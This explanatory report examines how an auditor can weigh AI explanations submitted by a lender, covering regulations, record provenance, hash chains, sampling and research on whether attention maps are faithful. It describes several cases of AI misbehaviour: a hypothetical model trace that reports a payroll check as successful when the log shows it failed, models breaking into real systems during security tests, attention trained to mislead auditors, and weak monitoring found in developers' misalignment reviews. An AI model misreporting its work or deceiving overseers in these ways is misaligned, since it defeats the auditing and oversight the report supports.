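The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. It divides validation into three parts:

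- *Conceptual soundness*: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense.
- *Outcomes analysis*: how the model's outputs compare with what happened in the real world.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as ways to assess a model's conceptual soundness when its theory is hard to evaluate. A saliency map could therefore go into the validation file, but the guidance does not require one or set a standard for its accuracy.

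Outcomes analysis is stronger evidence of whether a credit model predicts defaults, but it can miss discrimination. The applicant in file 17 never received a loan, so the lender will not learn whether this person would have repaid it. If the model wrongly refuses many foreign applicants, the repayment data that would show the error does not exist. To check for this, a bank could compare the repayment records of foreign and domestic borrowers near the approval threshold, or rerun applications with a different nationality.

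The lender's system probably falls outside the guidance. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. The guidance would cover a conventional scoring model with a SHAP chart, but not a language model that reads the same application and writes a reasoning trace. The agencies plan to ask for public input on generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consulting firm CRA.

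SR 26-2 is a weak legal standard even for the models it covers. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. A bank that submits maps "in line with SR 11-7" is citing a document that has been replaced, and SR 26-2 does not apply to language models.

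SS1/23, the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, is broader. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model covers qualitative inputs and outputs as well as numbers, so it can include a system that reads text and recommends approval or refusal. SS1/23 calls for independent validation and lists interpretability and explainability among the factors a bank may consider when rating a model's complexity, so a model that is hard to explain may need closer validation. Like the US guidance, it sets no minimum for how faithful a saliency map or a reasoning trace must be.

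### Reliability in US courts

If the refused applicant sued, a judge might have to decide whether a jury could see the lender's exhibits. Expert witnesses who rely on AI must already show under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 that their methods are reliable. The rules are less clear for non-expert witnesses. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The same gap would apply to a compliance officer who printed out the trace for file 17 without knowing how the model works.

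The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 that would have applied the tests for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Public comments were mixed. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed on whether a party should always need an expert to lay the foundation for such evidence.

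The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded with a narrower draft that covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to establish that it:

1. will help the judge or jury;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

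Under the note, a court should usually find that a system has not met the test if nobody can explain its results. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. However, the error rate must apply to the claim the party is making. A study showing that the lender's model predicts defaults well would not establish that its saliency maps reveal the influence of nationality. For that, the lender would need to know how often the maps miss a factor that changed the recommendation.

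None of this is law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to release the new draft for comment, and the committee above it also declined to act in June, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from a group concerned with civil litigation, refers to a symposium planned for October on whether the rule is needed. By the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The note's questions are still useful to an auditor, but a submitter cannot claim that its exhibits meet a federal standard for AI evidence.

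### Evidence from the company under audit

Financial auditors have long had to rely partly on documents from the company they are auditing. ISA 500, the audit evidence standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires them to consider how relevant and reliable such information is. The standard covers audits of financial statements, so it does not bind auditors of credit models, but the same reasoning applies to their work.

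Evidence is relevant if it is logically connected to the claim the auditor is testing, and this can depend on whether the auditor is looking for an overstatement or an understatement. ISA 500 gives the example of unpaid bills. To find out whether a company has overstated what it owes, an auditor can check that the bills in its accounts are real. That check will not find bills the company has left out, so the auditor has to look for those elsewhere, such as in later payments or suppliers' statements.

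A saliency map has the same problem. The tallest bar in the chart for file 17 is for missed payments, and an auditor can check whether they influenced the recommendation. To find an influence that the chart leaves out, the auditor has to change the fields on the application form that the chart shows as unimportant.

Under ISA 500, audit evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source, when the company has effective controls over producing it, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. There are exceptions. For example, an independent source may know too little to be reliable.

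Evidence from the audited company counts for less because the company has an interest in the outcome and controls what it creates, keeps and hands over. This is true even if the lender's staff sincerely chose the 50 files that they thought explained the system best. Under ISA 500, auditors may use such material, but they must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for their purpose, which includes checking its accuracy and completeness where necessary. A result that the auditor gets by running the model directly would therefore usually count for more than a test report from the lender, and the report would usually count for more than a screenshot of one favorable map.

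A submitter may also refer to ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification on the explainability of AI systems. ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject is still developing or lacks the agreement needed for a full standard. This one describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which ones suit the aims of different people at different stages of a system's life. The lender can use it to explain why it chose a certain method for its loan officers. It sets no minimum level of faithfulness, so a statement that the maps "follow TS 6254" is not evidence that they are correct.

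### Outside auditors for frontier developers

The largest AI developers are about to hire auditors who will have even less guidance. In September 2026, six companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes their requirements for outside evaluation as broad and reports that officials announced no means of enforcing them. The deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027.

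An auditor could thus start work a month before the standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. None of the dated commitments names an auditing standard or specifies what evidence an auditor may accept. If a developer hands over a large collection of reasoning traces to show that its model does not sabotage its work, the commitments give the auditor no guidance on how much to trust the traces.

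Each contract will probably determine what an auditor can see, much as agreements with developers shape what the evaluation group METR can see in its reviews. An auditor would do well to settle in advance whether it can choose the test cases, run the model itself and obtain unedited traces. Otherwise it may review only the evidence that the developer selected.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What the company must show | Must the explanation be accurate? | Who may test it |
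|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result | Yes | Data protection authority or court |
| US Regulation B | Specific, principal reasons for refusing credit | Yes | Regulators, or a court if the applicant sues |
| US guidance SR 26-2 (excludes generative AI) | Sound design and adequate performance; not enforceable | No explicit requirement | Independent validators; supervisors |
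| UK statement SS1/23 | Sound management and independent validation of models | No minimum for faithfulness | Independent validators; supervisor |
| Draft US Rule 707 (not in force) | Reliable AI output | Usually needs an expert's explanation; proof of a low error rate may help | Judge and opposing party |
| ISA 500 (financial audits) | Relevant and reliable evidence | Auditor checks accuracy and completeness as needed | Financial auditor |
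| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Nothing; it offers guidance on methods | No pass mark | No designated tester |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | No specified evidence | Not specified | Auditor that the company hires |

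## Checking where an exhibit came from and what was left out

None of these laws and standards sets out how to examine a saliency map or a reasoning trace. Before interpreting the lender's folder, the auditor should ask some basic questions about it, in this order:

1. Did the model version that the lender uses on its customers produce the exhibit?
2. Is a reasoning trace the model's raw text, or a summary that another model wrote?
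3. Did the lender record the exhibit when the model made its recommendation, or generate it later?
4. If a trace mentions a check, does a system log show that the check ran?
5. Could anyone have changed the record since?
6. Who chose the explanation method and the cases, and what did they leave out?

A bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the 50 traces came from a model the lender has since replaced, it hardly matters how carefully the lender stored them.

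### The model version

The auditor needs the exact model version, because suppliers often keep the product name when they update the model. The auditor also needs the standing instructions the lender gives the model with each application, and settings such as how much randomness the software uses when it picks tokens. A change to any of these could change the recommendation for file 17.

If the lender runs the model on its own servers, the auditor can compare *hashes*. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Matching hashes show that the lender holds the model file it documented, but not that its servers used that model for file 17.

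The check is harder when a supplier runs the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users currently cannot confirm which model answered them, since a routing service might have secretly substituted a cheaper one. Anthropic and its academic partners built a prototype, FlashProve, in which the provider commits to specific model parameters and then supplies a cryptographic proof that the model with those parameters produced a given response.

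*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that provable inference takes about 72 times as much computing per processor as ordinary use. That is far too much for a popular chatbot but perhaps not for a lender. The prototype handles about 110 tokens per second on one high-end processor, so 20,000 applications of 1,024 tokens each would take about 52 hours. But the lender's supplier would have to adopt the system, and its developers do not promise that the running code matches the protocol they proved secure. Even a valid proof would show only which model wrote the trace, not whether the trace gives the real reasons for the refusal.

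### Raw traces and summaries

In 2025, customers who used reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through a programming interface normally received a summary of the trace instead of the raw text. According to Anthropic's documentation, a different model wrote its summaries. These arrangements change, so the auditor should look up what the supplier provided on the date of the decision. A lender that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can record the raw text.

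Outside evaluators can see more of a model's reasoning than customers do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to raw traces from their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) later tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, with ten business days of access that included "visible reasoning". A financial supervisor examining a lender would have to ask for similar access, and the lender may be unable to grant it if its supplier provides only summaries.

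A summary can easily omit the one sentence an auditor needs. Suppose the raw trace for file 17 is 3,000 words long and says that a foreign citizen might leave the country before repaying. A 150-word summary would probably cover the missed payments and the monthly installment, and could leave out the remark about foreign citizens without saying anything false. If a summary mentions nationality, the auditor has a good reason to investigate, but if it doesn't, that is very weak evidence that the trace doesn't either. The raw trace has its own limits, partly because training affects what models write in their traces, but it contains everything the model wrote before its answer.

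### Recorded at the time or generated later

The lender may not have stored any traces when the model read the applications. If its staff ran file 17 again to prepare for the audit, they got a new trace, because the software draws tokens at random. If they showed the model its earlier refusal and asked for the reasons, the explanation is even further from the original trace, because the model wrote it with the decision already in its input.

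Running a file several times also gives the lender a choice of traces. Suppose the model mentions nationality in 70% of the traces it writes for file 17. The chance of getting at least one trace without it in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The lender could submit only that trace, and it would be genuine. The auditor should therefore ask how many times the lender ran each file and request all the results.

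Generating an attention map later is much less of a problem. If the lender stored the full text of the application and the model's response, it can feed both through the same model version and get practically the same attention weights. Some saliency methods use random samples, so their scores may vary from run to run unless the lender records and reuses the settings and the starting number for the random draws.

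### What the model wrote and what the system did

Something similar to the case of Pan's agent, which wrote that it had checked a user's permission, could happen at the lender. Suppose the trace for file 17 contains "I checked the stated income against the payroll database and the figures match." The system log has a request to the payroll database at 10:42:07 and an error message five seconds later, with no income data. The trace is genuine, but the model wrote that the check had succeeded when it had failed.

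The log is better evidence here because the software that made the request created the entry, regardless of what the model wrote afterwards. The log could still be incomplete. If it had no entry for the payroll database, the check might never have run, or the lender might not log that connection. The database's operator may have its own record of requests, which would help settle the question and would come from outside the lender.

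A log can also reveal something the trace omits. If the log showed that the system had retrieved a table of default rates by country while processing file 17, the auditor would know of another way nationality could have affected the recommendation. This is a reason to read the event log before the trace and list every source the system used. The AI Act will require such logs for high-risk systems.

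### Tamper-evident records

An auditor who arrives months later also needs to know whether anyone has edited the records. One way to detect edits is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash(n) = H(content of entry n, position n, hash(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function. If somebody deletes a sentence about nationality from the stored trace for file 17, the hash of that entry no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored hash doesn't hide the deletion, because the next entry still contains the old hash.

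*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that works this way. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, and the library detected the change every time. This result follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds on one processor core, so a lender would have little reason to reject the method as too slow.

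The chain doesn't protect against someone who controls the storage and recomputes every later hash after making a change. To make such changes detectable, the lender could regularly send the latest hash to an independent timestamping service or to the auditor. If someone then rewrote earlier entries, the chain would no longer match the hash held outside the company. Nakrani leaves this step to future work, so an auditor should ask whether a "tamper-evident" log includes it.

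An intact chain proves that the record has not changed since the lender sealed it, but not that the record is true, so the incorrect statement about the payroll check would pass. The chain also cannot reveal traces that staff discarded before recording one, but it can help the auditor find out whether recorded traces were left out. Because each entry has a position, the auditor can see that the 50 files in the folder come from a much longer series and ask for the rest.

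### Choice of method

The lender also chose how to explain each file. For a saliency map, it could use LIME, SHAP or one of several gradient-based methods. Most of these require further choices, such as which typical applicant to compare the real one with. Four methods, three comparison groups and five settings would give 60 possible charts for file 17. For the attention map, the lender could show any one of the model's 1,024 grids or an average.

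The freedom to choose an explanation method matters because the methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested six methods on four datasets, including credit applications, news text and images. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and based their measures of it on the answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same rank in both.

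Two invented charts for file 17 show how the measures work:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | Missed payments |
| 2 | Income | Income |
| 3 | Loan amount | Nationality |
| 4 | Time in current job | Loan amount |
| 5 | Rent | Age |

The charts share three of their top five features, so feature agreement is 0.6. Only the first two have the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.4. A lender that submitted only the LIME chart would have left out the chart that raises the question of discrimination.

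Krishna and colleagues found that the explanation methods they compared often disagreed, and that practitioners often used ad hoc rules of thumb to decide which explanation to follow. A single chart is therefore poor evidence unless the auditor knows what else the lender tried. The lender can reduce this doubt by recording its method and settings before it sees any results, or by letting the auditor choose them. Comparing methods does not establish which one is right, because even two methods that agree could both be wrong.

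### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, go further and argue that explanations generated after a decision should not be used at all when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Their argument has four steps:

1. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the person affected nor an examiner can contest.
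2. The model has only a coarse and incomplete picture of the world, which limits what an explanation can refer to.
3. Even within that picture, there is no single correct explanation against which to check the one provided.
4. The provider therefore has enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can successfully challenge, even without setting out to exploit a particular method.

The first step doesn't describe every lender. Some want to find discrimination in their own models, and a company that deals with the same supervisor for years has reasons to be candid. But an auditor cannot easily tell these lenders from the others. The second step is a greater problem for the applicant than for the auditor. If an applicant missed payments because of an illness and the form has no field for it, no explanation will include the illness. The auditor only wants to know whether a field on the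 form changed the result.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is right about the scores in a saliency map. Suppose the model refuses an application only when the applicant has both missed payments and a short employment history. One method might attribute the refusal equally to both factors and another might attribute it mostly to the missed payments, without either making an arithmetical mistake. But whether the model would have recommended approval if the nationality line had read "Austria" has a definite answer for a given version and settings, or a definite probability if the output varies. The argument is therefore much stronger against maps than against counterfactual tests. A lender could still report only the changes that suit it, so the auditor should decide which fields to vary.

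Not letting the provider choose the method would weaken the fourth step, but it would not make the chosen method faithful. Researchers have also made a model's explanations look innocent without changing its decisions. So even an auditor who chooses the method should compare the explanation with what the model does.

An explanation that counts against the lender remains useful even if Bordt and colleagues are right about the rest. If the lender's own chart showed nationality as a major reason for refusal, the auditor should take it seriously, because the lender would have had every incentive to pick a different chart. Their argument applies less directly to a reasoning trace that the model wrote before its answer, but a lender that can choose among ten traces has much the same freedom to pick a favorable one.

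### Examples that companies withhold

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the internal version for METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

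The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Someone who had read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much, a mistake that would become serious as the models improved. The review also had limits, since the reviewers worked only from the internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it did neither.

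Anthropic also gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized the company for fully redacting an incident that the review rated among the most informative. To its credit, Anthropic published these criticisms, but a review by a company's own model does not replace an independent one.

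Reviewers may see evidence that they cannot publish. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

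The four companies in METR's spring pilot had more freedom to keep unfavorable evidence from the public. Any of them could leave the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A reader of such a report cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew.

Redactions can be legitimate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report and found the redactions justified on balance. An auditor who sees only the redacted version cannot judge whether the redactions are justified, and should at least ask the lender for a list of what it withheld and why.

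### Fifty files out of 20,000

Suppose the lender's model has processed 20,000 applications, staff selected the 50 in the folder, and the auditor can reliably test whether the nationality line changed a recommendation. The auditor finds that it changed none of the 50. This shows that at least 50 recommendations, or 0.25% of the total, did not depend on that line, but the auditor still knows almost nothing about the other 19,950. Even if nationality had changed the result in half of all files, staff would have had 10,000 unaffected ones to choose from.

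With a random sample of 50, the auditor can calculate the chance of finding a problem. If nationality changed the result in a share p of all files, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

| Share of all files affected | Number of files | Chance that a random 50 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | about 40% |
| 5% | 1,000 | about 92% |
| 10% | 2,000 | over 99% |

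If the random sample contains no affected files, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that less than about 5.8% of applications, or roughly 1,160, are affected. This is a much stronger conclusion than the selected files allow, but it doesn't show that nationality never matters. To have a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of files, the auditor would need a random sample of about 300.

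The sample also has to suit the question. If 2,000 of the applicants are foreign citizens, a random 50 will include only about five of them. Even if an auditor found no problem in those five files, nationality could still have changed the result for up to 45% of foreign applicants. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats this group should draw all 50 files from it.

The calculation works only if the auditor tests each file by a reliable method, since randomly chosen maps are no more faithful than selected ones. It also requires a complete list of files, which even a cooperative company may not have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search found three incidents. While assembling files for METR, staff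 discovered a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

The lender's auditor could look for missing files by comparing the number of recommendations in the system log with the number of approval and refusal letters sent to applicants. The auditor should investigate any difference before drawing the sample, and should not tell the lender in advance which files the sample will include.

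## Testing an attention map

Suppose the lender passes the checks on origin and gives the auditor genuine attention maps for a random sample of files. They look much like the map for file 17, with dark shading on the missed payments and almost none on nationality. The auditor still has to find out whether the dark words influenced the recommendation and the pale ones did not. Attention weights are a poor guide to this, even when a lender chooses its maps honestly.

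### Weight and contribution

Because an attention map leaves out the value vectors, it can reverse the order of importance, as in this invented case with two words from the application form:

| Word | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "missed" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "Ghana" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

The map would show "missed" as more than twice as dark as "Ghana", although "Ghana" adds more than eight times as much to the result.

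*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. Previous studies had reported very large weights on punctuation and on the markers that separate passages. These tokens contributed little because their vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator markers, so the two tended to cancel out, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. An auditor therefore needs the values as well, because a simple rule can't correct the map.

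Even a large contribution may not affect the recommendation. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use what the head added.

Information also reaches the output by indirect routes. Suppose that in an earlier layer, the word "applicant", which comes after "Ghana" on the form, gives "Ghana" a weight of 0.5. In the last layer, the position where the model writes its recommendation gives "applicant" a weight of 0.4 and "Ghana" a weight of 0.01. The indirect route has a combined weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is 20 times the direct weight, but a map of the last layer would show "Ghana" as almost white. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect another by summing such products over every route. Attention rollout also multiplies weights across layers,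 but it still leaves out the values.

### Attention on uninformative tokens

Language models often put most of their attention on the first token, usually a marker that only signals the start of the text. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, went to the first token. They argue that sinks help by keeping the model from mixing too much information between tokens. In one attention head of a smaller model, the start marker had the shortest value vector, so attending to it changed very little.

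In models that read images, sinks also form on patches with little information, according to *BOS Summary* (2026). The paper also cites newer work that finds structured, global information in the sink, so an auditor should not assume that a sink never affects the output.

A map that included the start marker would be nearly blank everywhere else, so a lender may well remove the marker and rescale the remaining weights. If the marker had 80% of the weight and the missed payments had 8%, rescaling would raise the missed payments to 40%. They would then appear to dominate a head that was mostly idle. The auditor should ask for the original weights, including the marker's.

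### The choice among heads

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show how much an attention map can depend on the choice of head. They gave a small language model a report on a football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. For the same answer, one head put high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the kicker's three field goals, while two other heads highlighted parts of the report that seemed unrelated to the question.

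The lender's model has 1,024 heads, and each produces a row of weights for every token the model writes. If the model writes a 600-token reasoning trace before its recommendation, the lender has 614,400 rows to choose from. A row for the word "refuse" may have most of its weight on the trace and little on the form, because the model has already copied the relevant facts into the trace. The auditor needs to know which row the map shows, or how the lender combined several rows.

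Averaging over all heads avoids choosing them selectively, but it mixes useful heads with ones that contribute little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such averages can be quite inaccurate measures of influence. Capital One's researchers used this kind of average for their advertising model.

For image models, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) follows a common practice of averaging only the final layer's heads. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) warns that a few outlier tokens dominate the attention maps of several modern image models and recommends treating such maps as qualitative visualizations.

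### The debate of 2019

Researchers first tested these doubts systematically in 2019, on models now mostly of historical interest. Most were small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. One or two attention layers then combined the words or sentences into a prediction. These models lacked the stacked layers and hundreds of attention heads of a current language model.

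Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, began by comparing attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient. The other, leave-one-out, deletes the word and records how far the output moves. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages for each dataset and class were:

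| Comparison | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Attention and gradient, recurrent network | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| Attention and gradient, simple model that processes each word separately | 0.48 to 0.84 |

Attention agreed much better with the gradient when the model had not mixed information between words beforehand. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words could lower the correlations. But gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

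In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights and left everything else alone. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and the output often changed little, even when one word had started with a very large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model gave the review nearly the same score.

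Hospital records were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, moving attention away from the original words did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were strong evidence of the disease.

The shuffling experiments weaken the claim that the model recommended refusal because its attention was on the missed payments, since it might have recommended refusal even with its attention elsewhere. The experiments do not prove that the original weights were meaningless, because there may be several sufficient reasons for the same output.

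In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested an easier claim, that attention weights identify the most important items entering the attention layer, after any mixing of information by earlier layers. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the model's classification of the document changed. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a randomly chosen one. But in each of four datasets, removing it left the classification unchanged for at least 84% of the documents, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

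One reason may be that several sentences supported the same answer, so Serrano and Smith also removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed words or sentences before attention, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a "noisy" predictor of importance, and noted that they had not tested models with many attention heads.

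Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from the altered weights. A model learns its attention together with its other parts, they argued, so changing the weights by hand produces a combination that nobody trained. They also objected that an alternative explanation does not make the original false, because attention offers "an explanation, not the explanation". They proposed four tests:

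1. *Equal weights.* They trained models whose attention was fixed at the same weight for every word. On two news datasets, this reduced the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A map is of little use if the model performs just as well without its learned attention.
2. *Several training runs.* They trained the same model from eight random starting points. Attention was stable for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so large differences between maps of those patients are not remarkable.
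3. *Reusing the weights.* They gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights helped it.
4. *A trained adversary.* They trained a second model to give nearly the same predictions with attention as different as possible, for the whole dataset and not just one text at a time.

The adversary succeeded on all four datasets that they tried, though its attention was less extreme than the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found. Its weights were also much less useful to the simpler model in most cases, as the F1 scores for two of the datasets show:

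| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task, but that doesn't show which words mattered to the model for one patient. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer to the debate depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they caution anyone who hopes to read a single faithful explanation from attention. The lender needs a faithful explanation, so their reply does not justify using its maps as compliance evidence. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) added that a developer can train a model whose attention weights might mislead an auditor.

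### Whether the results carry over to current models

The debate produced no general answer. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the work that followed, reports that attention can be informative about grammar, where particular heads follow particular parts of speech. These patterns describe the model as a whole and do not explain single decisions. The overview also found few studies of models with many heads. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026), a review of 191 studies from 2016 to 2025, still describes conflicting views on whether attention is faithful. It separates studies that visualize attention or probe what it encodes from those that intervene in the model to find causes.

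The exact figures from 2019 don't apply to the lender's model, which has a very different design. But that model's many layers mix words far more thoroughly than one recurrent network does, and attention performed worst when words were mixed. Recent experiments on transformers suggest that the basic problem remains.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. If attention to these tokens helped the models retain context, predictions should have improved. Two models showed no significant improvement, a third showed gains at short distances and losses at longer ones, and a fourth seemed to get worse, though that result came from only two runs. All four models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and the researchers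 confirmed the increase in attention only over a distance of five tokens. The experiment is therefore modest evidence about a large commercial model.

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a test closer to the lender's case, using models that answer questions about images. The researchers covered the eighth of each image that received the most attention and checked how many correct answers changed. They did the same with random areas of equal size and with a second map, made by showing the model one strip of the image at a time.

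| Area covered | Answers changed, questions about text in photos | Answers changed, questions about general scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Highest attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Highest score on the strip-based map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did better than chance at finding the relevant text, but it missed most of what the other map found. On general scenes, it did no better than chance. The researchers were promoting their own map, so the third row should be read with some caution, but their interest in that map doesn't affect the comparison between attention and random areas. If the lender's model reads scanned forms, the auditor could run much the same test on them.

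A map may also look similar whether the model is right or wrong. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026), which studies models that analyze crystal diffraction patterns, reports only a modest contrast between the maps for correct answers and for one type of error. The paper presents its maps as diagnostics, not as proof of how the model works.

### Attention combined with interventions

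Attention becomes much more useful when researchers check it against changes to the input or the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of many texts and recorded how much less likely the model's original response became. From these results they learned a coefficient for each head, which is large if the head's weights are good at predicting the effect of a removal:

score of a passage = Σₕ coefficient(h) × average weight that head h gives the passage

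For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights and the stored coefficients. It performed about as well as methods that require many removals for each text. This supports Eggen and colleagues' view that attention can improve other explanation methods.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images, using the weights of 1,152 attention heads to predict what would happen if a region of the image were hidden from the model. The predictor learned only from cases in which the model's final answer was correct. An auditor looking for wrongful refusals would want evidence that the predictions also work when the model makes a mistake.

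A lender could adopt this approach, but it would have to learn the coefficients from some loan applications and test them on others. If nationality mattered in only a few applications, the random removals might include too few examples for the method to detect it.

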